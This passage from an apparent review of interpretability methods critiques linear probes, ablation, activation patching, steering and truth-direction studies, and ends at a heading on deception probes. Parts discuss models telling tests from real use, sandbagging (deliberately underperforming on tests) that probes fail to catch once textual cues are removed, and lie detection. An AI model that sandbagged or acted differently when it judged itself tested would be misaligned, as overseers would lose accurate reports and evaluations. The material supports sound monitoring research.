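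To separate format from content, researchers need data in which the two vary independently. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) uses such a dataset to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train probes for this on benchmark questions and real user requests, which also differ greatly in format. Devbunova added user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and conversational items from a dialogue test. The table shows the share of each type of prompt that probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests.

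| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual two groups | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to detect the layout of a benchmark question. It wasn't responding to length, which Devbunova had matched between the two training groups. Nor was it responding to formal language, since it almost never classified user requests rewritten in an academic tone as tests.

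The probe trained on all four groups did much better, and Devbunova takes this to mean that it learned the difference between testing and ordinary use. But the conversational items all came from one dataset, and a single language model did all the rewriting, so the probe could instead have learned to recognise that dataset and that model's writing. It also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use, although they are test items.

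### Textual leakage

Researchers also want probes to catch behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its output. A probe that depends on text describing the behaviour has little advantage over reading the transcript. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) examines this dependence in probes for bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). For sandbagging, the text might be a system prompt that tells the model to underperform, or written reasoning in which the model plans to. When the researchers filtered out such text, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

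They also trained models to behave in these ways without ever mentioning it. On these models the bias probe had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation, and the sandbagging probe had 0.51, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.89. The extra training may have changed the models in other ways, so the missing text might not explain the whole difference. But a probe would be most useful for catching silent sandbagging, and the score of 0.89 did not predict how the probe would perform there.

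Filtering can also miss cues in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) probed Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the emotions of characters in short stories, which were written under instructions not to use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms. Barenholtz took 709 stories that another researcher had generated with the same instructions, covering 12 emotions, and represented each story by averaging the static vectors of its words. This was enough to separate each emotion from the other eleven with an average AUROC between 0.84 and 0.88. Stories about grief share much of their vocabulary, even if the word "grief" never appears. A filter that removes only explicit mentions of a behaviour could leave similar cues in place, so even the filtered scores may overstate what a probe can detect without them.

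## Test whether the model uses the information

Even if a probe predicts where places are far more accurately than their spelling or typical neighbouring words could explain, the model might not use that information.

### Useless information that probes still find

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task for which a chosen property was useless, then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For the experiment on tense, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network choose between the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of unrestricted pairs.

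Probes detected tense about equally well whether or not it had been useful during training. In a network that averages the vectors it computes for a sentence's words, probe accuracy was 82.8% when tense was useless and 82.9% after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, but whether tense had been useful still made almost no difference.

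The automatic rules for sorting sentences by tense matched established labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. An artificial version of the experiment avoided this problem. Networks had to decide whether two strings started with the same letter, "a" or "b", and the experimenters inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it with accuracy well above chance. Larger networks kept more of this irrelevant information than smaller ones.

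Nobody can repeat these experiments exactly on a general-purpose language model, because almost any property of a text helps predict some word. But the experiments show that a network can contain information that its task doesn't require, so a high probe score is weak evidence that a model relies on the property for a particular output.

### Better probe scores without better grammar

If models relied on the grammatical structure that probes find, we might expect models with higher probe scores to be better at grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, checked this in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover the grammatical links between words in a sentence. They tested the models' grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it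 gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

Scores on the best-known of the three probes explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, which was not statistically significant, and scores on another explained none. BLiMP covers 13 grammatical phenomena. Only two of the probes had scores significantly related to accuracy on any of these, and only on the agreement between words like "himself" and the nouns they refer to. That relationship may be a coincidence, since scores on a control probe trained on word meanings correlated strongly with accuracy on irregular word forms. For some difficult sentence pairs, Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the probe had found the link that mattered, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe and the model succeeded or failed together only 40% to 60% of the time.

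This result is good evidence against using probe scores to forecast how well a model will do on a grammar test. It is weaker evidence about whether the models use the information. All 32 models might use the structure that the probes find but differ in other skills that BLiMP requires, and a sample of 32 could miss a moderate relationship. To find out whether a particular model uses the information, researchers need to intervene on that model.

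### Ablation

The most direct approach is to remove the information and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, on BERT's final activations. They then projected the activations onto the probe's nullspace, the set of directions that the probe's weights W ignore, so that

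W P h = 0

where h is the activation and P is the projection. Other directions might still reveal the property, so they trained a new probe on what remained, removed its directions too, and continued until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they had BERT predict words from the remaining activations.

Removing any large part of an activation is likely to do some damage, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. In this version of the test, the input included the word to be predicted, so BERT's accuracy was 94% before any directions were removed.

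| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
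| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes found the start and end of phrases with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the most common label. Removing this information from the final layer did no harm, so BERT was not using it there, though Elazar and colleagues suggest that it may have done so in an earlier layer. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing the same number of random directions, so the size of the removal alone does not explain the damage.

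The fall from 94% to 7% is much weaker evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations than it appears. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves very little, and removing random directions was almost as destructive. When the experimenters repeated the test with the target word hidden, both kinds of removal left an accuracy of 4.7%, so that comparison provides no evidence about whether BERT uses grammatical relations.

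An ablation can also remove information that accompanies the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct label for the removed property as an extra input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered from 12.3% to 92.7% for detailed parts of speech, but only from 7.1% to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations must also have removed other useful information. A full recovery doesn't prove that the ablation removed only the property, because retraining with the label may make up for other losses.

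Researchers should also test the ablated model on unrelated tasks. If removing a "refusal" direction makes a chatbot worse at arithmetic, a fall in refusals may be part of more general damage. They should also try new prompts, since the effect may depend on the wording of the prompts used to find the direction. The finding that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries also depends on the test, because removing them did slightly more harm than removing random directions when the target word was hidden.

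### Activation patching

Patching an activation from another run usually disturbs a model less than deleting part of it. Patching works best with two prompts that differ only in the property of interest. For example, GPT-2 Small, an early language model, can complete "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The correct answer stays the same if the first two names are swapped. If patching an activation from one version of the prompt into the other makes the model choose "John", then changing that activation can affect how the model uses the order of the names.

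A successful patch shows that the activation can affect this output. It doesn't show which part of the activation was responsible, or whether other components can have the same effect. The choice of prompts and of the quantity measured can also change which components look important, as Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. Useful controls are patching between prompts with the same name order, which should change the output little, and repeating the experiment with new names and sentences.

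To isolate the responsible part, researchers can patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If v is a direction of length 1, and p and p′ are how far the original and the other activation lie along it, the patched activation is

h + (p′ − p)v

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds v by training it to produce the desired change in output. The search optimises for success on the training prompts, so a fair test needs different prompts.

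### Patches that open a dormant pathway

A direction can pass this test even if the model never uses it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how with a tiny network that copies its input. The network multiplies the input by 1, 0 and 1 to get three hidden numbers, then multiplies these by 0, 2 and 1 respectively and adds the results. An input of 1 gives the hidden numbers (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1.

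The first hidden number changes with the input but can't affect the output, because its weight is 0. Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only the third passes the input to the output. Suppose we run the model on input 1 and patch in the activation from a run on input 5, along a direction that combines the first two numbers equally. Between the runs, the first number differs by 4 and the second doesn't differ, so the patch adds 2 to each. The hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5. The patch gets this result by using variation in the disconnected number to activate the dormant one, which makes it look as though the direction stores the input.

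Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal about the order of the names to heads in later layers, and that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search for the signal in that block and in the residual stream after it. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where a 100% reduction would mean no preference on average.

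| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole block slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it cut the model's preference for the correct name by almost half. Most of this effect vanished when the experimenters removed the part of the direction that can't influence the block's output. Such a part can exist because the block compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions with no effect on the output. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test.

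Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think such effects are real facts about a network's structure, and that the test for detecting them would also reject genuine directions. In the copying network, everyone agrees that the third hidden number is the genuine carrier. But an opposite change to the second number can cancel a change to the third, so the direction (0, 0, 1) also has a disconnected part. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patched along this new direction, the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

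Their calculation depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula requires a length of 1, and if we stretch (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the output is 5 again. This answers the objection, but the illusory direction has the same connected part apart from its length, so it also gives 5. In this network, either both directions pass the test or both fail. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the directions is artificial here, since rotating the hidden numbers would swap the directions' roles, so their case rests on GPT-2.

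Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch in GPT-2 changed only 4.2% of answers, which they count as a failure to find anything. A percentage fall in the model's preference, measured in log odds, can be misleading, since a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a fall of about 50%. But GPT-2 Small normally favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, so a fall of 46.7% would leave odds of roughly 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues reasonably reply that three components with effects of that size would together change the answer.

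The two sides agree that GPT-2 Small does not store the order of the names in this feed-forward block. They also agree that a successful patch needs further evidence before it can be treated as an explanation. Makelov and colleagues want separate evidence that the component has a role in ordinary runs, such as an effect from patching all of it. Wu and colleagues want tests on new examples. They criticise a second experiment in Makelov and colleagues' paper for training each direction on a single pair of facts, because a direction that makes the model output "Paris" in one sentence may have no effect for other cities.

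### When an intervention finds nothing

Dormant pathways can also hide a component's role. When an attention head is ablated, for example, other components can make up for its absence. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found such compensation and called it the hydra effect. An experimenter can check for it by holding the later components at the values they have without the ablation. If the answer now changes, compensation was hiding the head's effect.

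A null result can also occur when the information is spread over several components. Wu and colleagues trained a direction on each attention head in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and none of these directions could transfer the order of the names. A direction trained on the combined output of the attention block had the intended effect in about 48% of cases. Someone who tested only single heads would have concluded that the layer has no information about that order.

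Canby and colleagues (2024) define two requirements for edits of this kind. An edit is complete if it fully removes or changes the target property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. Amnesic probing removes only what linear probes can find. A later layer might still recover the property another way, so a null result wouldn't show that the model doesn't use it. Removing more directions makes the edit more complete but less selective, as happened with BERT's grammatical relations. Researchers can check completeness and selectivity by training new probes after the edit, one for the target property and several for properties that should have survived. The probe for the target should be of a different type from the one that guided the edit.

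### Steering

Steering is often the easiest intervention to try. If it changes the output, the added direction isn't disconnected, but it could still be dormant. In the copying network, adding 1 to the second hidden number raises the output by 2, even though that number is always 0 in ordinary runs. Steering alone therefore doesn't show that the model uses the direction.

The basic control is to add random directions of the same length at the same layer. Researchers should also measure unrelated behaviours and use prompts that had no part in choosing the direction. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows why the random control matters. It tests whether editing a model's internal concepts corrects its mistakes in clinical triage, identifying patients who need urgent help. The model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of 33,732 labelled medical concepts whose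 values an experimenter can set.

In 200 cases written by a physician, Steerling missed 85 of 132 hazards. For each case, the researchers edited the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of hazard. Their best setting corrected 17 of the 85 misses but caused the model to miss 25 of the 47 hazards it had caught. Editing random concepts in the same way corrected 26 misses and caused 29 new ones. The difference between editing hazard concepts and editing random ones was not statistically significant. The best setting also switched the hazard concepts off, although one would expect switching them on to help the model notice hazards.

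Without the random control, someone could have presented the 17 corrections as evidence that the model uses these concepts. Basu and colleagues attribute the changes to general disturbance, but the changes may simply be chance variation between runs. After the random edits, Steerling caught 44 of the 132 hazards, close to the original 47, but mostly different ones. We would expect this if its answers varied a lot from run to run, and the original answers did involve random sampling. Running the unedited model a second time would have shown how much of the change was due to chance.

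The experiment doesn't show that Steerling ignores hazards either. Almost all of its concepts were close to inactive, with 99.92% of values below 0.01, so the model may process hazards outside these concepts.

The "near-perfect internal representations" in the paper's full title are those of another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, in which a probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. That score is hard to interpret because the physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A detector that recognised only whether the physician had written a case would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

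Steering worked somewhat better in Qwen. The researchers took the average difference between the activations for hazards that Qwen caught and those it missed, and added it at various strengths. At strength 5, Qwen gained 10 more correct detections than it lost, while with a random direction it lost 6 more than it gained. At strength 10, steering corrected 19 of 79 misses and lost 4 of 65 correct detections, but the researchers ran out of computing time before finishing the random control. They also tested the direction on the same cases they used to compute it, so it still needs a test on new ones.

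### Several explanations of one behaviour

More than one explanation can pass all these controls. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network produces the same behaviour. A third study later found that each was partly right, and that the two couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed.

Interpretability researchers usually either find a circuit and then work out what its parts do, or start with a possible algorithm and look for matching parts in the network. Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches on networks small enough to search exhaustively. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, both approaches produced several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in random networks.

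For example, suppose a network must answer "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. It could check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on. Or it could check for "first on, second off" and for "first off, second on", and answer "yes" if either is true. These algorithms give identical answers for all four settings of the switches, so we can't tell from the answers which one the network uses. Examining its activations may not tell us either, if they match the intermediate steps of both algorithms.

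The result shows that the usual criteria for accepting an explanation, such as reproducing the network's behaviour or matching it under certain interventions, don't guarantee a unique explanation. It doesn't show that any particular circuit in a large model has more than one, although larger networks have more places to find alternatives. Researchers can test the explanations that meet these criteria against each other by finding an intervention for which they predict different outputs. For instance, the first algorithm for the switches predicts that blocking the signal for "both on" will make the network wrongly answer "yes" when both are on. If no available intervention separates the explanations, researchers should report all of them.

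### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

Researchers who start from an algorithm need a map between its variables and the network's activations. To test the map, they run the network on one input, change the activations so that one variable has the value it would have on a second input, and check whether the output matches the algorithm's output after the same change. The share of matches is called interchange intervention accuracy. Distributed alignment search (DAS) allows only linear maps, but networks might store variables in more complicated ways, so there seems to be good reason to allow nonlinear maps too.

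Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that this test becomes trivial if there are no limits on the map. If every input produces a different activation, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the activation and assign the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input. Swapping in a value from a second input may then call for an activation that no real input produces. The map can be chosen so that this activation makes the network give the required answer. The argument therefore needs distinct activations for distinct inputs, and enough unused activations that lead to each answer. Under these conditions, a perfect score excludes almost nothing, because it can come from the map rather than from the network's own computation. Causal abstraction methods of this kind can even find algorithms in networks with random weights.

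Pimentel and colleagues' argument about unrestricted probes has a similar consequence, with similar remedies. Researchers can limit the map before the test, for example to linear functions, and state this as an assumption about how the network stores information. They can fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights and see whether it scores as well. They can also test the map on inputs not used to fit it, though a flexible map may pass by learning the algorithm itself. Limiting the map to linear functions isn't enough on its own, since the direction that activated a dormant pathway in GPT-2 came from a linear search.

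### Stating the assumptions

Econometricians face a similar problem when they estimate causal effects from data, and they expect papers to state the assumptions under which the estimate would be correct. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want interpretability researchers to do the same. Researchers would state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and how they support it. They would then list their assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For the original work on names in GPT-2 Small, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every relevant pathway and that patching doesn't activate other pathways.

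Lin and Liu examined ten papers, and none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Five used a measure of success, such as the effect of a patch, to support a causal claim without separately stating what else would have to be true. Three partly did this. The two that kept the measure and the assumptions separate, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, were mainly written to criticise existing methods. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person classified them, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is.

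In a second audit, two people classified each of 30 papers. The audit again found no sections dedicated to assumptions, and it counted between 19 and 26 papers that used a measure of success in this way, depending on how the auditors resolved disagreements. But the two people read only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract would rarely reveal whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so the two readers would probably have found none even if such sections were common. Their agreement about whether papers disclosed assumptions was also low, at 0.26 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

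The proposal doesn't depend on these counts, since a causal conclusion needs its assumptions whether or not most papers state them. A more practical objection is that researchers would paste the same list into every paper, which Lin and Liu want reviewers to watch for. The requirement to test an assumption would be the hardest to satisfy by copying, because to find out whether a patch activates a dormant pathway, researchers have to run the test on the model they are studying.

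## Judge claims about belief and deception

A claim that a model lied is also a claim about what it believes. The usual evidence is a probe that separates true statements from false ones. Researchers train it on statements that nobody disputes, such as "Paris is in France", where truth coincides with several other properties that the probe could be tracking instead. The table lists the main ones, with examples where each differs from truth.

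| What the probe may track | Examples that separate it from truth |
|---|---|
| How likely the sentence is | "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false but ends with a likely word |
| The topic or wording | Statements about a new subject, in a new form |
| What most people say | Popular misconceptions |
| What a character in the text believes | A story whose narrator is mistaken |
| The answer the model is about to give | Questions that the model answers wrongly on purpose |
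| An instruction to deceive | Lies that nobody asked for |

### The word "not"

Topic looks the easiest of these to exclude, because researchers can train a probe on some topics and test it on another. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) did this with statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Meta's language model LLaMA 30b. Probes trained only on the other topics labelled 81% to 83% of the scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer.

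Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of these facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The same probes got only 37% to 41% of the negated statements right. That is worse than guessing, which would get about half right, but better than the roughly 18% expected of a probe that ignored the negation. Such a probe would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it had been right about the original. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised the probes' accuracy to only 53% to 60%.

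The probes may have learned whether the words in a statement belong together, as "earth", "orbits" and "sun" do. A probe that learned this would work on a new topic but not on a negated sentence. LLaMA could still represent truth in a way these probes missed. *Truth is Universal* describes a classifier designed to handle negation. It labelled simple statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

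### Contrast-consistent search

All these probes learn from labels that people supply. If the researchers share a popular misconception, they will label it as true, and the probe will learn to do the same. Researchers also can't label answers to questions that are too hard for them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

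The researchers turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). They run both through the model and save the activations. All the x⁺ texts end in "Yes" and all the x⁻ texts in "No", which would be an obvious difference for a probe to find, so they subtract the average activation of each group from its members. They then fit a linear probe that converts each activation into a probability p, by minimising

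L = (1/n) Σᵢ { [p(xᵢ⁺) − (1 − p(xᵢ⁻))]² + min{p(xᵢ⁺), p(xᵢ⁻)}² }

where n is the number of pairs. The squared difference is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always answering 0.5, so the other term penalises it unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 adds 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 to the sum, while two answers of 0.5 add 0.25.

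To answer a question, the probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). Because the probe was trained without labels, the loss doesn't determine whether a high average means "yes" or "no". Burns and colleagues tried both readings and reported the more accurate one.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels scored 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, hoping that the models would imitate the wrong answers. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A probe that only detected the answer UnifiedQA was about to give should have become less accurate too. The misleading prompts had little effect on most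 of the other models, so those results provide little evidence on this point.

### Any yes-or-no feature will do

Burns and colleagues expected few features besides truth to have this kind of consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions has it. Let h be 1 if a question contains an odd number of letters and 0 if it contains an even number. Now suppose a probe gives p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its loss on each question is

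[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0 + 0

since one of h and 1 − h is always zero. No probe can have a lower loss, and this one's answer to every question is h. The same holds for any other h. Farquhar and colleagues also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that any CCS probe has a counterpart with exactly the same loss and whatever answers one likes.

A low loss is therefore not evidence that the probe has found truth. The proof doesn't show which feature CCS will find in practice, since a linear probe may be unable to extract the number of letters from real activations. To find out, Farquhar and colleagues took prompts that asked whether a film review was positive and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, had instead learned to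 tell the two words apart perfectly.

In another experiment, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. They may have found a representation of what Alice believes, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the same result would also occur if the feature only indicated whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the proposed answer.

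A further experiment avoided this ambiguity by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. Alice sorted texts by topic, and the examples in the prompt showed her mislabeling the ones about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, though they were mostly right about other topics. Two simpler methods that also used no labels were less affected.

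One of those simpler methods finds the direction along which the paired activations differ most, without using logical consistency. Farquhar and colleagues found that it agreed with CCS more often than its accuracy would predict if the two were independent. This suggests that CCS succeeds on ordinary prompts mostly because pairing the texts makes the correct answer a prominent difference between them.

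Burns has suggested that only a few features of a model are likely to resemble truth, in which case researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many, because the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people also help a model predict text and may be about as consistent as the truth. Their experiments don't settle how many such features a model has. However many there are, researchers would need questions with known answers to choose between them, so they would again depend on the labels that CCS was meant to replace.

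### A truth direction that transfers

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, returned to labelled statements, but designed their datasets to separate truth from its rivals. Each dataset has a fixed form, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and some also have a negated version. Their main probe uses a direction found by simple subtraction,

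θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the average activation for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones. They tested it on three sizes of Llama-2.

The negated statements help to rule out that a probe is detecting likely text rather than truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though it makes the sentence false. Truth and likelihood therefore correlate at 0.85 in the ordinary statements about cities and at −0.63 in the negated ones. For translations, the correlations are 0.95 and −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings in text that was neither true nor false. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where truth and likelihood were negatively correlated.

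Garg trained text classifiers on Marks and Tegmark's statements to test how well wording alone predicts whether a statement is true. On the number comparisons, the classifiers were 97% to 99% accurate. A statement that begins "Ninety-five is larger than", for example, is much more likely to be true than one that begins "Fifty-two is larger than". A high probe score within these datasets is therefore weak evidence that the model represents truth.

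| Training statements | Test statements | Text classifier | Published probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% |
| Cities, ordinary and negated | Negated Spanish translations | 50% | 96% to 99% |

When tested on a new subject, the text classifiers performed at chance, while the probes remained highly accurate. The wording of number comparisons doesn't help identify the meaning of a Spanish word, so this result is strong evidence against the explanation that the probes detect topic or wording. Their success on the negated translations is also evidence against the explanations that they track how likely the text is, or only whether the words in a statement belong together.

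The transfer doesn't rule out that the probe tracks common opinion rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that their results can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". The transfer also doesn't rule out that the probe tracks a character's beliefs, since a model that represented the beliefs of a reliable encyclopaedia writer would label these statements the same way.

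*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a direction could arise. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on text that grouped true statements with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true from false along a line, which helped it predict whether the next statement would be true. A similar pattern appeared in pretrained language models. This makes it more plausible that models represent truth, but it fits equally well with the rival explanation that they represent what an encyclopaedia writer would say, because the signal is useful for predicting what a source will say next.

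### Changing a model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction. They showed Llama-2 two labelled examples, then a new statement about Spanish followed by "This statement is:". Let PD be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. They added the truth direction to the activations for false statements and calculated

effect = (PD* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

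where PD⁻ and PD⁺ are the values for false and true statements without any change, and PD* is the value for false statements after it. If PD is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the change raises the false ones to 0.3, the effect is 0.75. They did the reverse with true statements. The table shows the effects of directions from five sets of training data.

| Direction found in | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
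|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, ordinary and negated | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Intervening along a direction found in statements about cities can almost reverse the model's true-or-false judgments about Spanish vocabulary, so the model probably uses something the two subjects have in common. But the direction for likely text also had large effects, even though it predicted truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and likelihood are so strongly correlated in the translations. Repeating the intervention on the negated translations, where the correlation is reversed, would better separate the effects of truth and likelihood.

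Probes with similar accuracy had very different effects. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe, gave probes about as accurate on the translations as those found by subtraction. But in the 13B model, the direction it found from the city statements had effects of only 0.13 and 0.19, compared with 0.77 and 0.90 for the direction found by subtraction.

### Four conditions for belief

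A direction that affects how a model labels statements might still not be a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs, because beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. It's hard to work out which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading much of the internet, so requiring only beliefs that are reasonable given the training data would be a difficult standard to apply.

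Coherence requires the representation to respect logic. It should give the same answer for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and opposite answers for a statement and its negation. Its answers should also be consistent when statements are joined by "and" or "or". Researchers can test this without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent set of beliefs can't include both.

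Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the representation work across subjects. This is partly a practical condition, because a representation that changed with every subject wouldn't help us find out what a model believes about a new subject. Llama-2 meets the condition only partly. In the 13B model, the direction that separates true from false "larger than" statements is opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, so a probe trained on one kind would get the other backwards. In the 70B model, both kinds share a direction.

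The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation as an agent relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to take on a walk in the rain. If the experimenters shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should stop recommending an umbrella. Marks and Tegmark's intervention is a narrower test, because the model only had to label statements as true or false. Use doesn't require honesty, since accurate beliefs about the weather would also help a model mislead someone about it.

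A representation of what most people believe could do well on the first three conditions, because popular opinion is accurate about easy questions, fairly coherent, and available on most subjects. To distinguish it from the model's own beliefs, researchers need questions on which the two are likely to differ, such as questions about popular misconceptions that the model believes are false. If a model's correct plan for a task depends on rejecting a misconception, but the supposed truth direction marks that misconception as true, then the direction isn't tracking the belief that guided the plan.

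Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' argument that a language model can't have beliefs because all it does is predict sequences of words. They reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people track the truth in many areas because doing so helps them reproduce. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have nothing that meets their conditions for belief.

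Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, report better results with newer models. They infer a single number from a model's outputs, interpret it as a degree of belief, and check whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. It does for highly capable models, and predictability generally rises with capability. This is a good reason to describe such models as having beliefs when predicting their behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the beliefs belong to the model or to a character it plays consistently, since either would make its behaviour predictable.

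### Probes trained on deception

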